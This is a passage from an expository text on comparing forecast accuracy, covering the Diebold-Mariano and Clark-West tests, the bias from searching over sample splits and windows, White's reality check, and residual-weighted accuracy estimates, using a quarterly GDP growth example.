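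Failing to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that there is none. In the example, the 95 percent interval for the true difference runs from about −0.12 to 0.52, so the model could be slightly worse than the benchmark or far better. Reporting this interval is more informative than reporting only that the difference is "not significant".

Extreme quarters make the comparison even less certain. In the earlier example, two models missed one extreme quarter by 30 and 28 points, and the first was better in the other 39 quarters. Yet the DM statistic is only about 0.24 in absolute value and favours the second model, because the extreme quarter reverses the sign of the average difference and accounts for nearly all of its variance.

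Diebold stresses that the Diebold-Mariano test assumes only that the loss difference has a constant mean, a constant and finite variance, and stable autocorrelations. The individual errors need not meet these conditions, because a disturbance that affects both methods' losses equally cancels in the difference. But 2020 affected methods differently, so a forecaster should plot the loss differences before trusting the statistic. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu show that if relative accuracy shifts over time, the test can lose power because the shift inflates the variance estimate.

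### When one model contains the other

The running example's regression becomes the historical average if its five feature coefficients are zero. Economists call such models nested, and the standard DM test does not suit them. If the features are useless, the two models differ only by noise in the estimated coefficients. As the training data grow, that noise shrinks, and both the loss difference and its variance approach zero, so the DM statistic no longer follows a normal distribution.

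The noise also puts the larger model at a disadvantage. By the k/n rule, estimating five useless coefficients on 58 to 97 rows raises the expected squared error by about 7 percent on average over the 40 origins. A tie between the regression and the historical average is therefore mild evidence that the features contain some useful information.

Clark and West proposed removing this handicap. Let ŷ₁ and e₁ be the benchmark's forecast and error, and ŷ₂ and e₂ those of the larger model. They replace the loss difference by

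fₜ = e₁² − [e₂² − (ŷ₁ − ŷ₂)²]

If the features are useless, the larger model's forecast is the benchmark's plus noise, and the last term is what that noise adds, on average, to the larger model's squared error. The forecaster divides the average of f by its standard error and compares the result with 1.645, the one-sided 5% critical value, because only a positive value favours the larger model.

The term fₜ simplifies to 2e₁(ŷ₂ − ŷ₁), which is positive whenever the larger model's forecast differs from the benchmark's in the direction of the actual outcome. Suppose the benchmark forecasts 2 percent, the larger model forecasts 4 percent, and growth is 2.8 percent. The larger model's error is bigger (1.2 points against 0.8), but fₜ is +3.2. A significant Clark–West statistic thus shows that the features contain information about growth, but not that the larger model forecasts better, since it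 can pass the test with a higher RMSE than the historical average.

The adjustment is also approximate. Rossi and Inoue (2012) point out in *Out-of-Sample Forecast Tests Robust to the Choice of Window Size* that, with a fixed-length rolling window, the adjustment is exact only if the benchmark has no coefficients to estimate, as with a forecast of no change.

The ordinary DM test errs in the other direction for nested models, rejecting the small model too rarely at short horizons. In a forum post about *DMARIANO*, a procedure in Estima's statistics software, Clark therefore calls a rejection in favour of the larger model a good sign that the larger model is more accurate. A bootstrap, which simulates the distribution of the statistic, is more accurate than either shortcut but takes more programming.

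### Methods as estimated, or models at their true parameters

These tests address two different hypotheses. West's approach compares models at their true parameters, the values that unlimited data would give. Giacomini and White compare methods as a forecaster would use them, with coefficients estimated from a limited window, so estimation error counts against a method.

Rossi and Inoue give a simple case in which the answers differ. Suppose that a series has a true mean of 0.25 and noise with a standard deviation of 2. One method always forecasts zero and the other forecasts the average of the last R quarters. Their expected squared errors are

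4 + 0.25² = 4.0625 and 4 + 4/R

With its true parameters, the second model is more accurate because it would forecast 0.25 every time. When its parameters are estimated, it is more accurate only if the window length R is above 64. With R = 20, its expected squared error is 4.2, and forecasting zero is better. The two methods are equally accurate only at R = 64, so the Giacomini–White hypothesis is about a method combined with a window length.

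Someone choosing a method for next quarter needs the Giacomini–White comparison. An economist who wants to know whether interest rates help predict growth needs West's test or the Clark–West test. The Giacomini–White statistic for unconditional accuracy is the same as the Diebold–Mariano statistic, but the theory requires a training window of limited length. With an expanding window, the model improves as its training data grow, so the mean of the loss difference drifts. Diebold considers the test approximately valid if that drift is small. As the window grows from 60 to 99 quarters, the regression's estimation error falls from about 10 to 6 percent of the squared error, which is a modest drift compared with the noise in 40 quarters of forecasts.

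Diebold also objects to using the test to compare models. He intended it for forecasts whose source may be unknown, such as surveys or market prices. If the forecaster has the models, comparing them on the full sample is simpler and more powerful. In the running example, an F-test of whether the five feature coefficients are zero would use all 98 rows instead of 40 errors. To choose among several models, Diebold recommends the BIC or the similar Akaike criterion (AIC), calculated on the full sample.

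His argument is strong for simple regressions in a stable economy, but weaker when conditions change or when the method is a machine-learning model without a clear count of coefficients. Staněk chose between two standard methods, exponential smoothing and an autoregressive type of model called ARIMA, on 24,000 quarterly series from the M4 forecasting competition. Choosing by the AIC gave the method that later forecast better 48.4 percent of the time, and choosing by a rolling-origin test with only eight errors per series did so 54.8 percent of the time. Staněk thinks the AIC probably did worse because some series were not stationary and because it assumes squared errors, while the competition used percentage errors.

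### Searching over splits, windows and models

All the critical values so far assume that the forecaster ran one test. Forecasters usually run several, because they have to choose the first origin, the window length and the features, and are tempted to do so after seeing the results.

Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated the effect of searching over the first origin. Using an expanding window, they compared a benchmark with a larger model whose extra features were useless. They tried every split from 10 to 90 percent of the sample and kept the one that most favoured the larger model. The table shows how often the larger model seemed to win.

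| Level of the test | One useless feature | Five useless features |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 3.7 percent | 5.5 percent |
| 5 percent | 15 percent | nearly 22 percent |
| 10 percent | 25 percent | 38 percent |

False wins are most common when the test period is short. Searching only over splits between 80 and 90 percent of the sample, which would leave 10 to 20 test quarters in the running example, raises the false-win rate of a 5 percent test above 10 percent. Real differences are easiest to detect with an early split, because it leaves the most test quarters. This is a reason to start before quarter 60 when testing whether the features contain information, but not when measuring how well the method forecasts with today's amount of data.

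In one of their applications, the result depended heavily on where the sample was split. They added four factors, extracted from 131 economic indicators, to a simple autoregression for monthly US inflation. The p-value was close to one with the earliest splits, in the 1970s, but fell below 0.10 with splits from 1980 to 1982, and the lowest value over all splits was about 0.02. A researcher who happened to start the test period after 1979 could have reported that the factors improved the forecasts, but the result was not significant at the 5 percent level after allowing for the search over splits.

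Searching over window lengths is just as harmful. In simulations with 200 observations, Rossi and Inoue tried every rolling window from 30 to 170 observations and kept the best result. Tests at the 5 percent level then gave false positives 17.5 to 25.3 percent of the time, depending on the type of test. Trying only five windows raised the rate above 13 percent. Larger samples did not solve the problem.

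Trying many models raises the chance that a useless one will appear to win. If 20 useless models had independent results, there would be a 64 percent chance that at least one passed a 5 percent significance test. Real candidates have similar errors, so the true chance is lower, but working out how much lower requires a calculation that accounts for their similarity. The problem is harder to see in published work because, as Hansen and Timmermann point out, a researcher who runs a single test may have chosen its design based on what others had already tried.

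### Allowing for the search

One remedy is to use critical values that account for the search over splits. For one extra feature, Hansen and Timmermann find that the smallest p-value over all splits must be below 1.3 percent to be significant at the 5 percent level. For five, their rejection rates imply a threshold just under 1 percent.

Rossi and Inoue's version accounts for trying many window lengths. For two models that are not nested, the forecaster computes the DM statistic for every window length from 15 to 85 percent of the sample and compares the largest absolute value with 2.75 instead of 1.96. The forecaster can instead check whether the average absolute value exceeds 1.74. In the running example, the windows would range from 15 to 85 quarters, and 15 quarters would barely be enough to estimate six coefficients.

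Robust tests can strengthen a finding. Rossi and Inoue re-examined models of exchange rates, which economists have struggled to forecast better than a random walk does. With a single 120-month window, one model beat the random walk for Canada and the United Kingdom, and another did so for Canada and Italy. The robust test found much more evidence of predictability, mainly at shorter windows, perhaps because the relationships had changed over time. Rossi and Inoue acknowledge that they did not correct for searching over countries and models.

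White's reality check is the standard tool for comparing many models. In *A Survey of Recent Advances in Forecast Accuracy Comparison Testing*, Corradi and Swanson (2012) rank it with the Diebold–Mariano and West tests as a key contribution.

1. Compute each model's average loss difference from the benchmark and note the largest.
2. Subtract each model's average from its differences, so that no model has an advantage.
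3. Draw blocks of test quarters at random, with repetition, to make an artificial test period of the same length, using the same quarters for every model.
4. Note the largest average difference in the artificial period, and repeat steps 3 and 4 many times.
5. The p-value is the share of artificial periods with a larger best result than the real one.

Each artificial period uses the same quarters for every model, so similar models get similar scores, and adding a near-copy of an existing candidate barely changes the p-value. With 40 quarters the p-value is rough, because the two pandemic quarters may appear several times in one artificial period and not at all in the next.

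A model confidence set contains the candidates that could still be the best. The forecaster tests whether all candidates are equally accurate, drops the worst if the test rejects equal accuracy, and repeats until the test no longer rejects it. The remaining set includes the best method with a chosen probability, such as 90 percent. With 40 errors, most candidates usually remain because the evidence is too weak to rule them out. The forecaster can then use the simplest remaining method or average the forecasts of all of them.

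Fixing the design in advance does not reduce a test's power. If the forecaster writes down the first origin, the window, the features, the loss and the treatment of 2020 before computing any errors, a single test at the 5 percent level keeps its intended false-positive rate. The report can still include other designs as robustness checks, provided it includes every one that was tried.

The last remedy is to hold back the most recent data for a single test. In the running example, the forecaster could make every decision on errors up to 2022Q4, then run the chosen method once on the 12 quarters from 2023Q1 to 2025Q4. This removes the bias caused by the search, but a test on 12 quarters would detect the difference of 0.2 only about one time in ten. It can expose a method that fails badly, but it can't reliably confirm a modest improvement. If the forecaster revises the method after seeing the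 result, those 12 quarters become validation data too.

### Using the training errors to reduce the noise

Staněk tries to estimate forecast accuracy more precisely by using the model's errors on its own training quarters (the residuals), which forecasters usually ignore. Residuals are too small to estimate forecast accuracy directly, but they show which quarters were hard for any model. An unusually large surprise in a quarter produces a large forecast error and, once that quarter enters the training window, a large residual. Subtracting part of the residual therefore removes some of the surprise's effect from the accuracy estimate.

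To avoid bias, Staněk adds residuals back elsewhere. In a stationary series, the residual for a given position in the training window, such as the 13th quarter, has the same expected size whichever quarter the window starts in. If the weights on all residuals in the same position add up to zero, they do not change the expected value of the estimate. Among all such weights, Staněk derives those that give the estimate the smallest variance. In his example, he trains a model on the first 16 of 20 observations, then refits it on observations 5 to 20 solely to obtain residuals. The table gives the weight on each squared error.

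| Observations | Forecast error | Residual, trained on 1–16 | Residual, trained on 5–20 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | – | 0.048 | – | 0.048 |
| 5–8 | – | 0.096 | −0.048 | 0.048 |
| 9–12 | – | 0.146 | −0.096 | 0.050 |
| 13–16 | – | 0.197 | −0.146 | 0.051 |
| 17–20 | 0.250 | – | −0.197 | 0.053 |

The conventional estimate gives each of the last four observations a weight of 0.25 and ignores the rest. Staněk's version gives each of the 20 observations a total weight of about 0.05, so it averages chance errors over 20 observations instead of four.

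In simulations with a persistent series, weighting reduced the variance of the estimate by 45 percent with 50 training and 25 test observations, and by 27 percent with 50 of each, which is closer to the running example. The gain is larger when the test period is short relative to the training window. Using the same weights in a DM test also made it much better at detecting real differences and, with 20 errors, reduced the false-positive rate from 9.8 to 7.2 percent.

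Staněk then tested the method on all 100,000 series from the M4 competition. For each series, he estimated a model's error from the known data and compared the estimate with the actual error on the data the organisers had withheld. The new weights lowered the mean squared error of these estimates by 13.0 percent for exponential smoothing and 10.6 percent for ARIMA. For the 24,000 quarterly series, the reductions were 15.8 and 13.5 percent. For quarterly series with both a trend and a seasonal pattern, they were about 7 to 8 percent and not statistically significant. For the 1,561 quarterly series with neither, which most resemble GDP growth, they were 15.4 and 19.5 percent.

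Better estimates of accuracy hardly improved the choice of method. On the quarterly series, choosing with the new weights identified the better of the two methods 55.1 percent of the time, compared with 54.8 percent for the conventional average. Staněk notes that the weights that best estimate one method's error are not necessarily the best for comparing two methods.

The method assumes stationarity, but most M4 series violate this, so the results show some robustness to trends and seasonal patterns. A regime change is a harder case. Suppose the noise variance in the 20-observation example rises from 1 to 4 at observation 17 and stays there. Ignoring errors in the coefficients, the conventional estimate of the mean squared error averages 4, which is correct for the new regime. Staněk's estimate averages about 1.64, because four-fifths of the total weight is on observations before the change.

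If the extreme quarters are temporary, spreading the weight may help, but the cancellation can fail. The lag-1 feature for 2020Q3 is so extreme that a least-squares line fitted to data including that quarter passes close to it. The quarter's residual is then much smaller than its forecast error was, so subtracting part of the residual removes little of the bad luck. In the running example, the forecaster could compute both estimates for a rolling window. A large gap between them would suggest that the test quarters differed from the training quarters, and the conventional estimate would then be safer to report, though noisier.
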